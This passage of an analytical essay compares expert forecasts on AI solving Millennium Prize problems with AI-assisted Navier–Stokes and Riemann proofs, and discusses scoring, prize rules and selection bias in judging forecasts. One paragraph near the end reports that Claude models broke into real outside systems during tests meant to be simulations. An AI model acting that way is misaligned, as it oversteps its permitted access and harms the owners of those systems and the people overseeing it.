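| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 46% |

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities mentioned that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. The last column extrapolates that rate, assuming solutions arrive at random, which gives about a 9% chance of at least one more by the end of 2027. For the first two dates, the median expert's forecast was therefore about what one would expect if mathematicians continued as before and AI contributed to whatever they solved.

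OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the same problem, and Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI had helped solve two of the problems more than a year before the first deadline.

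As a forecast of a date, 10% was too low in the sense that a higher number would have scored better. If LEAP scores the question as a "yes", an answer of 10% has a squared error of 0.81, and an answer of 50% has an error of 0.25. One such event can't show that the experts were badly calibrated, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But a reader who had trusted the 10% and 50% forecasters equally should now think the second is five times as likely as the first to have had the better model of the world.

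Many of the low forecasts rested on a claim about character. Panelists wrote that these problems required deep conceptual breakthroughs, that current language models could not produce them, and that AI would need "entirely new architectures", such as a combination of neural and symbolic methods. This argument has two parts, which have fared differently:

- *The problems need new concepts.* This was wrong for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which isn't a prize problem itself but is closely related to one, and doubtful for Navier–Stokes, where the main method already existed. It may still be right for the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that its proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas.
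- *Current language models can't produce new concepts.* The Navier–Stokes proof hardly tests this, because a model could find the proof without doing so. If mathematicians find new concepts in Claude's part of the Riemann proof, the claim will be in serious trouble.

One panelist, an expert in the field, wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. The first part of this describes the Navier–Stokes proof fairly well, but the panelist underestimated what known techniques could achieve.

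OpenAI's model seems to be a "current" language model, because OpenAI describes it in the usual terms of prompts and output tokens and mentions no change of method. Defenders of the claim about architecture could still dispute this. OpenAI began training the model in late August 2026 and hasn't published its design, so outsiders can't rule out a different kind of model. Lean doesn't seem to have been the missing symbolic part either, because the agents found the proof before the 17 hours of formalisation.

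The optimists were also partly wrong. They expected improved language models, tools such as Lean and human collaboration to be enough, and this was roughly right. But many relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, and a different company solved it. Some also expected AI to help through numerical exploration, but the proof is analytical.

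Some panelists gave low answers for a reason unrelated to AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider a solution. The only prize so far came more than seven years after publication. Forecasters who assumed that a solution would not count until it won the prize called the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, however good AI became. An answer of 10% could therefore combine a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem by 2027 with a 20% chance that the solution would count in time.

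Under the prize rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute can't consider OpenAI's solution before September 2028, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) acknowledged that Lean had confirmed the Riemann proof but defended unhurried evaluation and the need for human understanding. If LEAP's question depended on the award, it would almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027, and forecasters who gave low probabilities would score well even though AI had done what many of them thought it couldn't.

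The words "substantially assist" avoid most of the dispute over credit. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, which is still enough for "assist". But one panelist noted that the contribution had to be something people would probably not have produced without AI. That is harder to establish, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were already close to a Navier–Stokes solution, and mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

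### Whether forecasts of character have done better than dates

In recent forecasts, experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would reach a given level. In LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of that post noted that the set had only 15 problems, so the jump was smaller than it sounds. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

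The forecasts of character have a more mixed record. Ngo's order of events has roughly held, the complaint about original insight is out of date in mathematics but not in Epoch AI's research tasks, and the claim that AI needed a new architecture to solve a Millennium Prize problem looks wrong. These results do not show that experts predict character better than dates, since the Millennium Prize case counts against both. One of the main reasons for the low forecasts was a wrong belief about what language models can do. Muehlhauser thought capabilities were easier to predict than designs, but many of these experts based their forecasts of the capability on their view of the design.

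The comparison is also unfair because dates are easier to get wrong. A forecast of 14% can be checked against one correct figure, while "original insight" can be redefined after the event. Ngo gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether he deserves more credit than someone who thought the same order slightly more likely than not.

Judging forecasts before their deadlines introduces another bias. A forecast that AI won't do something by the end of 2030 can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until 2030 is over, so in December 2026 it can only be wrong or unresolved. For the same reason, a count made today includes predicted dates that were too late but omits many that will turn out to be too early.

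An early example may not settle a forecast of behaviour. Most of Grace and colleagues' respondents expected at least some AI systems in 2043 to find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The incidents make the forecast look sensible, but it was about the systems of 2043, and developers have 17 years to change how their models behave.

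The choice of cases matters even more. Ngo's prediction is interesting now partly because it was nearly right. If 17 experts each make three predictions and each prediction has a 20% chance of coming true, about ten will come true by luck, and anyone looking back can find an impressive one. The mathematical results came from two companies within three months and probably reflect the same improvement in AI, so they aren't separate tests.

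Even a fair selection would have to be much larger to show whether character forecasts or dated ones are more accurate. Suppose that three of five character forecasts and one of five dated ones had come true. If both kinds were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would appear about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 40%, researchers would need roughly a hundred independent forecasts of each kind.

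They would also have to choose the forecasts, and the rules for judging them, before knowing the answers. LEAP has begun to collect suitable material. In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists to forecast METR's time horizons and to say what would enable or block AGI. The time-horizon question has a numerical answer, but the AGI question is closer to one about character, and someone still has to decide how to score it.
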